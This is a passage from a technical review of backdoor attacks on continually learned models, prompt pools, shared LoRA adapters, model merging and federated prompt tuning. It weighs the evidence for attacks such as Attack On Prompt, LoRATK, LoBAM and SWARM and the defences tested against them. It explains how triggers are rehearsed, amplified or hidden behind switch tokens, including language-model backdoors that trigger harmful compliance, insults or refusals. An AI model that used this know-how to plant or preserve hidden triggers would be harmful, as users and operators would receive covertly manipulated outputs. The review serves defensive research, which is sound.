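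Results on other models and data varied widely. With DeepSeek-VL, the gap grew from 12.03 points at release to about 70 after two rounds, so further clean training can apparently make this kind of backdoor more harmful. When Luo and Shu prepared the attack on HAM10000 and tested it on HIBA, which contains skin images from a different patient population, the final gap was only 4.75 points with LLaVA and 8.84 with DeepSeek-VL.

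Spectral Signatures, one of two defences applied at each stage, removes training examples with unusual features. At release, it lowered the attack's success rate (the share of the target group's triggered images that got the attacker's answer) from 63.7% to 57.7%, but after two rounds the rate was 89.6%. The defence suits this threat poorly because a victim who downloads a finished model never handles the examples that poisoned it.

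Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean data. Pruning 30% reduced the final success rate from 94.8% to 76.6% and the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points. Luo and Shu argue that the remaining gap is large enough for a fairness audit to flag. However, Qwen2.5-VL had gaps of 5.81 to 7.31 points on clean skin images after the same two rounds, so a 5.7-point gap alone is not clear evidence of a working backdoor. The 76.6% success rate is much stronger evidence that pruning failed to remove it.

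### Freezing, regularisation and replay compared

Methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve a backdoor, because it is part of what the model has learned. *BadGCL* (2026) makes this argument formally for models that learn from graphs, such as networks of linked documents. If the attacker has prepared the backdoor well, and later updates are small and keep the clean loss on the first task low, the backdoor loss also has a low upper limit. The paper counts replay, regularisation and freezing as ways of keeping updates small. This assumption is doubtful for replay, given how far the weights moved with A-GEM.

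Cui and colleagues tested freezing and replay directly. They took a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and a P-Trojan backdoor, and fine-tuned it on mathematics and programming in three ways:

| Later training | Attack success | Accuracy on SST-2 | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.83% | 45.80% |
| All weights, with clean SST-2 examples | 100% | 87.79% | 46.20% |
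| Some weights frozen | 100% | 94.95% | 9.80% |

Both ways of protecting the old task also protected the backdoor. The replayed examples contained no triggers, so the backdoor survived without further training on poisoned examples. Cui and colleagues also used replay for their main results after mathematics and programming, so replay partly explains the near-perfect persistence they report.

This finding may not apply to other backdoors. P-Trojan's trigger is designed so that clean training on SST-2 strengthens it, and replaying SST-2 examples provides that training. Clean training weakened ordinary triggers. In a LLaMA model with a billion weights, clean SST-2 training reduced the rare-word trigger's success rate from 87% to 4%, and the rate was 2% after the later tasks, with replay. Whether replaying clean examples removes or preserves a backdoor may therefore depend on how sophisticated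 the backdoor is.

Luo and Shu also found that replay strengthened their backdoor. After two rounds with replay, the gap between men and women was 71.29 points, and the attack succeeded on more than 98% of women's triggered images. Replay may have widened the gap by as little as 2 points or as much as 44, because Luo and Shu report gaps of 58 to 69 points for the other three learning methods in this comparison but 27.55 to 32.95 points in their main results for the same model and dataset. It is also unclear whether the stored examples included poisoned ones, which would have taught the model the backdoor again.

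Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks via Purification*, warn about this second possibility. If an attacker poisons a task's data and the operator stores some of the poisoned examples, every later round of replay will reinforce the backdoor. They also argue that regularisation can protect weights that already carry a backdoor, and that freezing a task's module makes any backdoor in it hard to remove. These arguments are plausible, but Lin and colleagues offer them as reasons for their defence and do not test them separately.

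In the table below, a direct test means that researchers trained the same kind of backdoored model with and without the method. The other cells give results only with the method in use, so they do not show whether the method caused those results.

| Method | Backdoors not designed to last | Backdoors designed to last |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Direct test, one round: 100% success in LLaMA with low-rank training, 14% with full fine-tuning. No direct test over two rounds: TrojFair and BadFair faded | Direct test: P-Trojan at 100% with some weights frozen, 67% with none |
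| Regularisation | No direct test: three attacks declined under learning without forgetting | No direct test: the latent task backdoor averaged 90.8% in ResNet18 |
| Replay | No direct test: three attacks declined under generative replay | Direct test: P-Trojan at 100% with clean replay, 67% without |

The two direct tests on P-Trojan cover one model and one kind of trigger, and the frozen version trained some of the language model's own weights. Neither test covers a prompt pool, where *Attack On Prompt* aims for a trigger that works after every later task. Researchers could test regularisation directly by repeating the latent attack without the penalty, but the model would then forget its first task as well. To tell whether the backdoor fades faster than the model's ordinary ability on that task, they would need to report clean accuracy on it alongside attack success, as Cui and colleagues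 do.

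## Poisoned training data in prompt-pool learning

*Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, AAAI 2025) studies how a backdoor in a prompt-pool learner fares over a sequence of tasks. In its scenario, an operator gets the training images for each class from a different supplier, and one supplier is an attacker. The attacker wants the system to give their class's label to any image that contains the trigger. This should work on images of every class, including classes the system learns later, and should still work after the last task.

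The attacker cannot see the operator's model, its training or the other suppliers' images. They can alter a few of their own images while leaving the labels correct, which makes this clean-label poisoning. The backbone is clean and frozen, and the other suppliers' data is clean, so any backdoor has to form in the keys, the prompts or the classifier during the operator's training.

### How the trigger changes the selected prompt

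The trigger is a faint pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to the pixels of an image $x$:

$$x' = x + \delta$$

The same pattern is meant to work on every image. The attacker finds it by training a substitute learner on public images and their own class, then adjusting the pattern until the substitute becomes more confident that images containing it belong to the target class.

When the operator trains on the supplied images, the pattern appears only in images with the target label, so it predicts that label perfectly. The pattern already pushed the substitute towards the target class, which may be why the operator's learner needs few examples to link the two. Later tasks contain no triggered images, so their data never pairs the pattern with a different label.

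In the earlier toy pool, the keys were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the system selected the first prompt for an image with the query $(0.8, 0.6)$. Suppose the trigger changes that image's query to $(0.28, 0.96)$. The similarities are now 0.28 for the first key and 0.96 for the second, so the system selects the second prompt. If training has associated that prompt with the target class, the model gives the image the attacker's label. An image from a different task would start with a different query, but a strong enough trigger could move that query to the same part of the space, and the system would then select the same prompt.

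Nguyen and colleagues observed this kind of shift in an attacked DualPrompt learner, where ordinary images were spread fairly evenly over the stored prompts while triggered images concentrated on particular ones. In a variant of DualPrompt, they found that triggered images were most similar to the key of prompt 2, which ordinary images matched least.

These observations do not show that the shift in prompt selection causes the wrong label. The attacker optimizes only for the target label, so the shift could be a by-product. In DualPrompt, triggered images might also select the expert prompt of a task without poisoned data. That prompt has not been trained on the trigger, so the backdoor would have to work through the general prompt or the classifier. An experimenter could test whether the shift is necessary by forcing each triggered image to use the prompts that its clean version would select.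 If the attack still worked, the shift would not be necessary.

The frozen backbone also prevents poisoned training from changing a triggered image's query, which depends only on the backbone and the image. Poisoned training can still pull keys towards that query and change the prompts and the classifier.

### Rehearsing against a changing learner

A trigger that works on one prompt pool may fail after later tasks change the pool. To prepare for this, the attacker first makes a trigger for the current substitute, then alternates between updating the substitute's prompts on public images it has not yet seen and adjusting the trigger. The final trigger therefore has to work on a series of different pools.

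The toy pool shows why this could help. Suppose a weak trigger gives an image the query $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a strong one gives it $(0.28, 0.96)$. Both select the second prompt at first. Then a later task pulls the first key from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, close to the queries of its own images:

| Trigger | Similarity to second key | Similarity to first key, before | Similarity to first key, after |
|---|---|---|---|
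| Weak | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Strong | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The weak trigger now selects the first prompt and loses its effect, but the strong trigger still selects the second. An attacker who tested only the original pool would have seen both triggers work. Rehearsing the attack on a changing pool favours the trigger with the larger margin.

The substitute resembles the attacked learners more closely than the threat model implies. It uses the same settings as L2P, and five of the six learners share its backbone, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The sixth, HiDe-Prompt, has a backbone from a different training method, and the attack still succeeded more than 93% of the time. An attacker could reasonably expect an operator to use a popular public model, but the results provide little evidence about backbones that are private or very different.

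The public images matter less. In most experiments, the substitute trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Attacks on a collection of bird photographs worked equally well when the substitute trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes are mostly unrelated to bird species. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to prompts mapping the backbone's original labels to new ones, a mapping the trigger can disrupt whatever the images show. The victims in BadBone did reuse the backbone's original outputs, but L2P trains a new classifier, so the mapping is only an analogy here.

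### Results on six learners

The main experiments use ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues divided the classes into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and poisoned a random class from the first task. The victims were L2P, DualPrompt, CODA-Prompt, HiDe-Prompt and two variants, L2P-PGP and DualPrompt-PGP, which restrict the direction of each prompt update to reduce forgetting. All worked in the class-incremental setting. The table gives the attack success rate after the last task, averaged over three runs:

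| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76% | 99.56% | 98.24% |
| L2P-PGP | 99.33% | 99.36% | 98.84% |
| DualPrompt | 99.57% | 99.26% | 96.17% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.83% | 99.17% | 97.01% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65% | 94.66% | 93.79% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16% | 96.55% | 71.27% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.04 points compared with learners that had no poisoned data, and in a few cases it rose slightly.

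They also attacked four of the learners on CUB200, a dataset of images of 200 bird species, split into five tasks. Every attack success rate was at least 99.93% with either set of public images.

These figures average the success rate over images from all the tasks so far, so they combine persistence and spread. In the notation introduced earlier, the figure after task $t$ is

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} s_{j,t}$$

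if each task counts equally. When the average is very high, both properties must hold. For L2P with ten tasks, the ten rates add up to 995.6, so even if nine were perfect, the lowest could be no less than 95.6%. The trigger therefore worked on images from every task after the last one.

An average of 71.27% over 20 tasks is harder to interpret. The trigger might work about 71% of the time on every task, or it might work almost perfectly on fourteen tasks and hardly at all on the other six, which would leave some classes nearly safe.

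CODA-Prompt's lower rate may come from its use of a weighted mix of all its prompts. L2P uses only the best-matching prompts, so a trigger that selects poisoned prompts can exclude the clean ones. With the toy query $(0.28, 0.96)$, CODA-Prompt's mix is $0.28\,P_1 + 0.96\,P_2$, and the poisoned second prompt has 77% of the total weight. If the pool had 19 clean prompts, each with a similarity of 0.28, the poisoned prompt's share would drop to about 15%. This fits the steep fall between 10 and 20 tasks.

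Nguyen and colleagues give the same explanation but did not test it by switching the mixing on and off in one learner. CODA-Prompt also differs from the attacker's L2P-style substitute in other ways, and its results varied most between runs. The attack's lowest success rate was still about 70%, so mixing alone is a poor defence.

### Poison that arrives early or late

In another experiment, the poisoned class came in the first, fourth or last of ten tasks. L2P's final success rates were 99.56%, 99.61% and 99.89%, and those of L2P-PGP were similar. The slight rise with later poisoning is consistent with less forgetting, but it is small compared with the variation between some of the runs.

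Poison in the first task has to survive training on nine more tasks and work on classes that the system has not yet learned. Poison in the last task does not have to survive further training, but its trigger must make the system classify images from the nine earlier tasks as a new class. One delivery of poisoned images could therefore compromise every class in a system that had behaved properly for nine tasks.

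### Why an earlier attack faded

Nguyen and colleagues compared their attack with Narcissus, an earlier clean-label attack that also needs only the target class's images and a set of public images. Narcissus worked well after the first task but weakened as the learners trained on more tasks. At the end of the CUB200 sequence, its success rates ranged from about 10% to 58%, depending on the learner and the public images. Label Consistent, an older clean-label attack, did much worse than both from the first task onward, because it does not suit an attacker who has data from only one class.

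Narcissus shows that freezing the backbone doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will persist in a prompt pool. However, the comparison doesn't establish that rehearsal made the new attack last. The version of Narcissus tested lacked the rehearsal stage, but it also used a different loss and received only as much training as the first two stages of the new attack. On ImageNet-R, making the initial trigger took 0.2 hours and the rehearsal took eight hours, so the new trigger may have lasted partly because the attacker spent far longer improving it.

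Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of rehearsal rounds and found that more rounds did not consistently increase the success rate. This helps an attacker who doesn't know how many tasks will follow, but it is odd if repeated exposure to a changing pool is the main reason the trigger lasts. A fairer test would optimize a trigger for the same time and with the same loss against a substitute that never changes.

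### How much poison the attack needs

The attacker altered at most 25 images, all from one class. Nguyen and colleagues give this as 0.1% of ImageNet-R and 0.5% of CUB200, but the altered share of the class is much larger. The ImageNet-R training set has about 24,000 images in 200 classes, or 120 per class on average, so 25 images are roughly a fifth of an average class. CUB200 has only about 30 training images per class, so 25 would be most of them.

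Whether to measure poison as a share of the whole training set or of one class depends on how the data is inspected. A random sample of 100 ImageNet-R training images would probably miss the poison, since it would contain about 0.1 poisoned images on average, while a sample of ten images from the poisoned class would contain about two. The pattern is faint, so a person may not recognise a poisoned image even when looking at one. An automatic check should compare images within each class or supplier.

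Smaller amounts of poison also worked. Against L2P with ten tasks, five altered images, still about 4% of an average class, gave a success rate of 91.86%. With fewer than five, the success rate fell to 13.76%.

The attacker also makes the trigger three times stronger at test time than during training. In the supplied images, it changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. At test time, the change can reach 48, or about 19%. Earlier clean-label attacks do the same. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can digitally alter the test image quite heavily, and they don't show how well the original faint trigger would work. A system that checks incoming images for unusual noise may also be more likely to detect the attack than one that checks only the training data.

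### Testing the trigger on clean learners

To check that the trigger was not just an adversarial perturbation, Nguyen and colleagues applied their triggers to learners trained only on clean data.

The result depended entirely on the loss that the attacker used to optimise the trigger:

| Clean learner | Trigger made with softmax loss | Trigger made with sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| L2P, 10 tasks | 74.18% | 0% |
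| DualPrompt, 5 tasks | 34.18% | 0% |
| DualPrompt, 10 tasks | 42.85% | 0% |
| DualPrompt, 20 tasks | 96.93% | 0% |

With the softmax loss, the trigger sent up to 96.93% of images to the target class on clean learners. A researcher who tested it only on poisoned learners could have mistaken this effect for a highly persistent backdoor. With the sigmoid loss, the rate was 0% on clean learners and 99.56% on the poisoned L2P learner with ten tasks, so the poison accounts for essentially the whole effect in that case.

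The two losses treat competing classes differently. A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $s_k$. The softmax loss for the target class $c$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

which falls only if the target's score rises relative to the others. The sigmoid loss judges each score separately, and its term for the target is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_c}}$$

Suppose the target class scores 3 and "cat" scores 5. With only these two classes, softmax gives the target a probability of 12%, so the attacker's search keeps adjusting the pattern until the target scores higher than "cat". Sigmoid gives the target 95% regardless of the score for "cat", so raising the target's score further gains little. A learner trained on clean data would still answer "cat", but poisoned training can strengthen the target's response to the pattern enough to give it the highest score.

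This explanation, which follows the one in *Attack On Prompt*, is incomplete. The sigmoid loss also has terms that push down the scores of the other classes, including the cat's. The difference is that each term depends on only one score. The experiments support the change of loss much better than this reasoning does.

Nguyen and colleagues also recorded how often the target was among a clean learner's five highest-scoring classes. This happened for more than 92% of triggered images with the softmax version and between 0% and 2.68% with the sigmoid version. Picking five of the 200 classes at random would include the target 2.5% of the time, so the sigmoid trigger did almost nothing to raise the target's ranking before poisoning.

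### Detection and repair

Nguyen and colleagues tested the defences on L2P. Neural Cleanse did not flag the learner after the first, fifth or tenth task. The method searches for compact triggers, so it is poorly suited to detecting one that covers the whole image.

STRIP blends each test image with several clean images and checks whether the predictions vary. They should vary for an ordinary image, while a strong trigger should force the same label every time. After each of the ten tasks, predictions for triggered images varied over a similar range to those for ordinary images, so STRIP missed the triggered images too. Blending may disrupt a faint pattern more than it disrupts a solid patch.

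Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images did not remove the backdoor either. With 1,200 stored images, attack success was still 98.96% after ten passes through the data and 97.02% after twenty. This agrees with the earlier results on language models, where clean data often provided little training signal to change the response to a trigger.

Min and colleagues' feature shift tuning was the only defence that worked. It replaces the classifier's weights with new ones and penalises any return to the old ones while retraining on clean data. Attack success fell to 0%, but the defence also caused some forgetting. With 1,200 images, accuracy fell from 62.43% to 56.87% after ten passes and 53.75% after twenty. With 600 images, one version of the method ended at 40.53%.

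Nguyen and colleagues call the method impractical because of this loss and because the operator gets no sign that an attack has happened. An operator with good reason to suspect a supplier might still accept a loss of 5.6 points. The need for stored data is a more serious problem, since many operators choose prompt pools to avoid storing any.

The stored images must also be clean. The 1,200 images amount to six per class, but in this scenario the attacker is the only source of images for the target class. If a fifth of that class is poisoned, six images chosen at random will include at least one poisoned image about three times out of four. The operator would need a trusted second source for every class that might be a target. The experiments don't show whether the method works if a few of the stored images are poisoned.

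The success of feature shift tuning suggests that the old classifier was important to the backdoor. Resetting only the classifier and leaving the keys and prompts unchanged would test this and show whether the backdoor can be removed with less computation.

### Monitoring and pruning prompts

Since particular prompts were selected more often for triggered images, Nguyen and colleagues suggest two defences that they did not test. An operator could monitor which prompts are selected for test images and raise an alarm if the same few appear unusually often, or could delete prompts that are rarely selected for clean images.

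Monitoring would take little extra computation because the system already computes the similarities, and the operator wouldn't need to know the trigger. It would work best if an attacker sent many triggered images together. A single triggered image among thousands would hardly change the overall frequencies, so the operator would have to judge each image by the prompts it selects. Suppose triggered images always select a prompt that only 1% of ordinary images select, and one image in 10,000 has the trigger. An alarm on that prompt would flag about 100 ordinary images for each triggered one. That might be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second check.

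Ordinary changes in the inputs could also cause false alarms. A wildlife camera might photograph the same kind of bird all morning, and the model could select the same prompts for all those images. Comparing each image with others that received the same predicted label would reduce these false alarms. CODA-Prompt makes no selections to count, but an operator could monitor the weights it uses to mix prompts.

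The operator could run a similar check during training, while the images are still available. If a fifth of the images in one class select different prompts from the rest, that class is worth inspecting. However, the trigger is only a third as strong in the training images as at test time, so it may not move the poisoned images' queries far enough to change which prompts they select. Natural variety within a class could also produce the same split.

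The main reason to doubt that monitoring would work for long is that an attacker who knew about it could search for a trigger that produces the target label without an unusual choice of prompts. The existing attack isn't designed to cause unusual choices, so avoiding them may take little extra effort.

If ordinary images never use the second prompt in the toy pool, the operator can prune it, and the triggered query $(0.28, 0.96)$ then has to use the first. Whether this stops the attack depends on where the backdoor lies, since a classifier that has learned to respond to the pattern may still give the target label with a different prompt.

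It is difficult to tell which prompts are unused without old data. If the operator measures use on images from the current task, prompts that serve earlier tasks will look inactive, and deleting them would cause the forgetting that the pool was meant to prevent. In DualPrompt, deletion could remove the expert prompt for an entire task. The operator could record how often each prompt is selected for each task before discarding that task's data, but those counts would include any poisoned images.

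A defender can relearn a suspect prompt instead of deleting it. *BAPLe++* (2026) proposes this for medical models that match images with text. The defender trains a new prompt on a small set of clean labelled images, with a penalty that pushes its class descriptions away from those the suspect prompt produces. The operator of a prompt pool would first have to work out which prompt to replace, and would need a different version of the penalty if the pool's classifier doesn't use text.

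Some newer learners remove the keys. *Key-Value Pair-Free Continual Learner via Task-Specific Prompt-Prototype* (2026) argues that when inputs are matched against a pool of all tasks' prompts, interference between tasks can affect which prompts are chosen. The argument is about ordinary accuracy, but removing the keys would also stop an attacker from redirecting images through them. It wouldn't prevent a backdoor in the prompts or the classifier.

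### Later evidence

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of *Attack On Prompt*. A later paper, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring*, appears to overlook it. The later paper calls persistence in class-incremental learning an open question and presents its own attack, PBTO, as the first in that setting that is both persistent and targeted. The ImageNet-R results in *Attack On Prompt* are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the claim applies only to learners that keep changing their main weights.

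*BadGCL* cites the attack but does not test it, because the attack depends on prompt tuning and does not carry over to ordinary graph networks. However, one of the paper's experiments comes close by targeting TPP, a graph learner with a frozen backbone and a separate prompt for each task. TPP estimates which task an input belongs to and applies that task's prompt. On four datasets with 20 to 35 tasks each, a backdoor planted in the first task still worked 100% of the time after the last task, even when the learner had to choose among all classes.

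This supports the view that isolated prompts preserve a backdoor, but the attacker controlled all of the first task's training, including the loss, whereas the supplier in *Attack On Prompt* could only alter images. The experiment also measured attack success only on inputs from the poisoned task, so it shows that the backdoor persists but not whether it spreads to other tasks.

Other results in *BadGCL* show that the class-incremental setting can be much harder for an attacker. The paper adapted Guo and colleagues' latent task backdoor to graph learners with replay. The attack's final success rate was about 78 to 85% when the learner was given the task, but only 3 to 6% when it had to choose among all the classes. Compared with these results, the success rates above 93% in most of the prompt-pool experiments are striking, although the data and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

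Lin and colleagues' purification defence filters each task's images before training. They tested it against three attacks, all of which change the labels of the poisoned images, and none of the attacked models uses a prompt pool.

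## Adapters and prompts supplied by other people

The supplier in *Attack On Prompt* could only alter training images, and the backdoor formed when the operator trained on them. Someone who publishes a finished adapter or prompt chooses its weights directly. An operator may download such a module and attach it unchanged, let software pick one from a library, merge it with others, or average updates from several contributors.

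Downloading adapters is common. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *LoRATK* that a search for "LoRA" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned more than 36,000 results. Low-rank updates made up over 92% of the adapters shared for each of four popular language models. A downloaded adapter can be harmful without any merging. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes a harmful adapter for text-to-image models. With it, the model generates the attacker's chosen image 99.8% of the time when a request contains the trigger word, and behaves like the clean model on other requests.

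### A library that feeds later tasks

*GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a continual learner that reuses public adapters. The study involves no attacker. The frozen backbone is Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion weights that handles text and images. The library starts with 28 adapters for text tasks and 22 for tasks with images. For each new task, the system picks the adapter whose description best matches the task's definition. It fine-tunes that adapter on the new task and adds the result to the library, where later tasks can start from it.

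Many of the text adapters were made for a different backbone, the text-only Qwen2.5. To reuse them, Dinh and colleagues run the same text through both models and fit a matrix $T$ that converts the new backbone's features into approximately those of the old one. An adapter $BA$ then becomes

$$B\,(A T^\top)$$

The conversion is meant to preserve the adapter's responses and does not separate wanted ones from unwanted ones, so a backdoor might carry over to a backbone that the attacker never targeted. The backdoor might also be lost, because the text used to fit $T$ would probably not contain the trigger.

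Starting from a public adapter raised average accuracy from 82.2% to 83.3% on ten text tasks and from 76.2% to 78.3% on five tasks with images. These gains are modest given the risk of using weights from strangers.

The selection step never loads an adapter's weights. It relies on a description that a language model writes from the adapter's model card, which the publisher writes. Dinh and colleagues say that an inaccurate description can only lead to a less suitable adapter. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a malicious publisher could write a card that closely matches a popular task to get a poisoned adapter selected. The system does record which adapter each new one started from, so an operator who discovered a poisoned adapter could trace its descendants.

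GRAFT's experiments don't show whether a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning. Here the backdoor is in the weights that training changes, and an adapter $BA$ behaves like the two-layer network considered earlier. Clean training can weaken or strengthen the adapter's response to the trigger if $A$ maps triggered and ordinary inputs to similar values. That could easily happen, because $A$ compresses thousands of features into a few numbers (most often 16 in the text library). If the backdoor survives, every task that starts from the adapter may inherit it.

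### Selecting, adding and averaging

The way a system applies its modules determines which inputs a poisoned one can affect. In a simple example, a layer has one output, which is positive for the correct label and negative for the attacker's. An ordinary input is $(1, 0)$, and the trigger changes it to $(1, 1)$. The backbone's weights are $W = (1, 0)$, a clean adapter adds $B_1A_1 = (0.5, 0)$, and a poisoned one adds $B_2A_2 = (0.5, -4)$. Both adapters add 0.5 to the output for an ordinary input, so testing without the trigger doesn't distinguish them.

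| How the system uses the adapters | Resulting weights | Score, ordinary input | Score, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the clean one | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Selects the poisoned one | (1.5, −4) | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Adds both | (2, −4) | 2 | −2 |
| Averages both | (1.5, −2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |

When each task has its own adapter, the trigger works only if routing selects the poisoned one. The other tasks are safe if the operator specifies each input's task, but if the system infers the task from the input, the trigger may influence the selection, as it did in the attacked prompt pools.

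When adapter updates are summed, as in $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, a poisoned adapter acts on every input, including those from tasks whose own adapters are clean. O-LoRA's penalty might even protect the backdoor by keeping later updates out of the directions needed to cancel it.

Averaging halves the poisoned contribution, from −4 to −2, but the triggered input still gets the attacker's label. If one of $n$ averaged adapters is poisoned, the triggered input scores $1.5 - 4/n$. With three adapters this is 0.17, and the trigger fails. A learner that averaged all its adapters after each task would therefore weaken the backdoor as it learned more tasks, whereas summing them would leave the poisoned contribution at −4.

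The contribution is exactly halved only if the system averages the products $BA$. Some systems average the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, which gives

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right)$$

The poisoned product now has a weight of only a quarter, but two cross terms combine clean matrices with poisoned ones. Depending on their signs and sizes, these terms can leave the trigger's effect above or below half.

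### What survives a merge

In LoRATK, the attacker trains one adapter that contains only a backdoor, merges it with useful adapters that other people have shared, and then publishes the results. Merging requires no further training, so the attacker can put the same backdoor into many adapters. Liu and colleagues tested backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help.

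How well the merge works depends on which layers the backdoor uses. Language models alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. When Liu and colleagues removed the feed-forward part of a backdoor adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Training the backdoor only in feed-forward layers also made it merge better, probably because many task adapters change only the attention layers.

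Before merging, the backdoors worked almost every time. The table shows the results after merging feed-forward backdoors into task adapters for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights:

| Task | Accuracy, clean adapter | Accuracy, merged adapter | Attack success, merged adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 87.53% | 84.82% | 95.83% |
| Medical questions | 65.03% | 62.68% | 98.00% |
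| Programming | 43.7% | 34.87% | 99.60% |

When the backdoor adapter instead changed the same layers as the task adapter, attack success on the common-sense tasks fell to 55.33%.

Normal performance fell slightly on question answering and substantially on programming. With Mistral, another language model, and a version of the attack that used three triggers at once, programming accuracy fell from 34.3% to 19.65%. Some combinations also did much worse than average. In one combination on Llama, the merged adapter answered only 57.63% of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 86.71% for the clean adapter. A user who tested the merged adapter against the original would notice such a loss, but might miss it without ever having tried the original.

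The success rates are averages across three backdoor behaviours, which can differ widely. In one test with matching layers, the merged model complied with all triggered harmful requests, but the insult and refusal backdoors worked only 11% and 14.5% of the time. The figures for harmful requests are the hardest to interpret because fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can itself weaken a model's safety training, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often a clean adapter complies with the same requests. The evidence is better for insults and refusals, which incomplete triggers set off only about 4% of the time. Their success rates also stayed above 90% in the corresponding feed-forward merge.

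In one experiment similar to the averaging example, the feed-forward backdoor succeeded 91.43% of the time with both adapters at full weight. Halving both weights, which averages the adapters, cut this to 66.63%, while task accuracy rose slightly, from 84.89% to 86.65%.

An operator can also merge a poisoned adapter with clean ones after downloading it. Liu and colleagues tried this with a clean adapter designed to make models safer, giving it 40% of the weight in the merge. Attack success with the medical adapter fell only from 99.57% to 90.55%.

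### Making up for dilution

An attacker who expects merging to dilute the poison can strengthen it in advance. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LoBAM* by merging one poisoned vision model with five clean ones, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. BadMerging, an earlier attack designed for merging, succeeded 98.56% of the time after the merge when the attacker had trained all the weights, but only 57.33% of the time with a rank-8 update. The rank-8 training had moved the weights a distance of 5.30 from the original model, compared with 129.37 for full training.

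Simply multiplying the whole poisoned update didn't help. Attack success fell below 1% once the multiplier exceeded 2. LoBAM trains a poisoned model and a clean one, both with low-rank updates, and enlarges only the difference between them:

$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}})$$

In the toy layer, the poisoned and clean adapters differ by $(0, -4)$. If the poisoned adapter is averaged with five clean ones without amplification, the triggered input scores $1.5 - 4/6 = 0.83$ and the attack fails. Amplifying the difference by $\lambda = 4$ lowers the score to $1.5 - 16/6 = -1.17$, and the attack works. An ordinary input scores 1.5 in both cases.

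On Yin and colleagues' first set of six datasets, LoBAM succeeded between 98% and 99.4% of the time under three merging rules, and 74.51% of the time under AdaMerging, which learns a separate weight for each model. The attack also worked on another contributor's task. The attacker trained on CIFAR-100 and had only a few pictures of the target class from a dataset of scene photographs, yet the trigger worked on 98.97% of the scenes under one of the rules. In a separate test that merged eight models, the attack still succeeded 95.38% of the time on the attacker's own task.

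Yin and colleagues don't report the merged models' accuracy on ordinary images, so their results don't show whether the amplification harms performance on normal tasks. They also don't test the trigger on a merge of only clean models. These gaps make LoBAM weaker evidence than LoRATK about whether a merged model would appear useful.

They argue that an amplified model can stay about as close to the original as a clean one does. At a multiplier of 6, the amplified model's distance from the original was 57.03, compared with 61.82 for the clean contributors' models. But those contributors had trained all their weights. In another experiment, all the clean contributors used low-rank updates, and the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. The distances for these clean models are not reported, but the poisoned models were only about 4 to 9 from the original before amplification. If clean low-rank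 models move a similar distance, the amplified model would stand out clearly in a collection of low-rank adapters.

### Modules that are harmless until combined

Testing modules one at a time can miss a backdoor that needs two of them. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes SWARM, an early attack of this kind. A cloud provider trains prompts for a customer's image task and keeps one extra prompt vector, called the switch token, which it can attach or remove while running the service.

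On average over 17 datasets, the model without the token correctly classified 61.50% of ordinary images and 60.82% of images with the trigger. With the token attached, it gave 97.90% of triggered images the attacker's label and correctly classified 59.95% of ordinary images, close to the 61.48% of a model with no attack.

The provider alternates between training the two modes. It first trains the ordinary prompt vectors so that the model labels images correctly with and without the trigger. It then freezes these vectors and trains the switch token so that the model assigns triggered images to the target class. Both steps also adjust the trigger. Another penalty keeps the features of ordinary images similar with and without the token. Without this penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the token attached fell from 76.36% to 69.75%.

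A customer who tests the service without the token could use the exact trigger and still find no sign of the backdoor. One detector did no better than guessing when the token was absent. The provider trained the ordinary prompts to resist the trigger, so testing without the token doesn't show how the trigger would affect an honest provider's prompts.

SWARM requires control over the running service. Someone who downloaded all the prompt vectors, including the switch token, would have an ordinary backdoored model that responded to the trigger in testing. A prompt pool could create a similar risk without a malicious provider. L2P puts several prompts in front of each image, so a contributed prompt might pass every test until a second one arrived and the system selected both. The SWARM experiments don't test prompt pools or sequences of tasks. Later training might also change the ordinary prompts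 enough to stop the switch from working.

### One prompt with twenty contributors

In federated prompt tuning, contributors keep their images private and send a server only their versions of a shared prompt. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack on this arrangement. The main experiments used 20 contributors, each with images of five classes that no other contributor had. In each of 20 rounds, the server sent everyone the current prompt, each contributor trained it on their own images, and the server combined the results. One contributor was malicious throughout.

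The frozen backbone was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its features with the text features of each class name. In the default version, the learned prompt replaces the words around the class name, such as "a photo of a". Training the prompt can therefore change the text features but not the image features.

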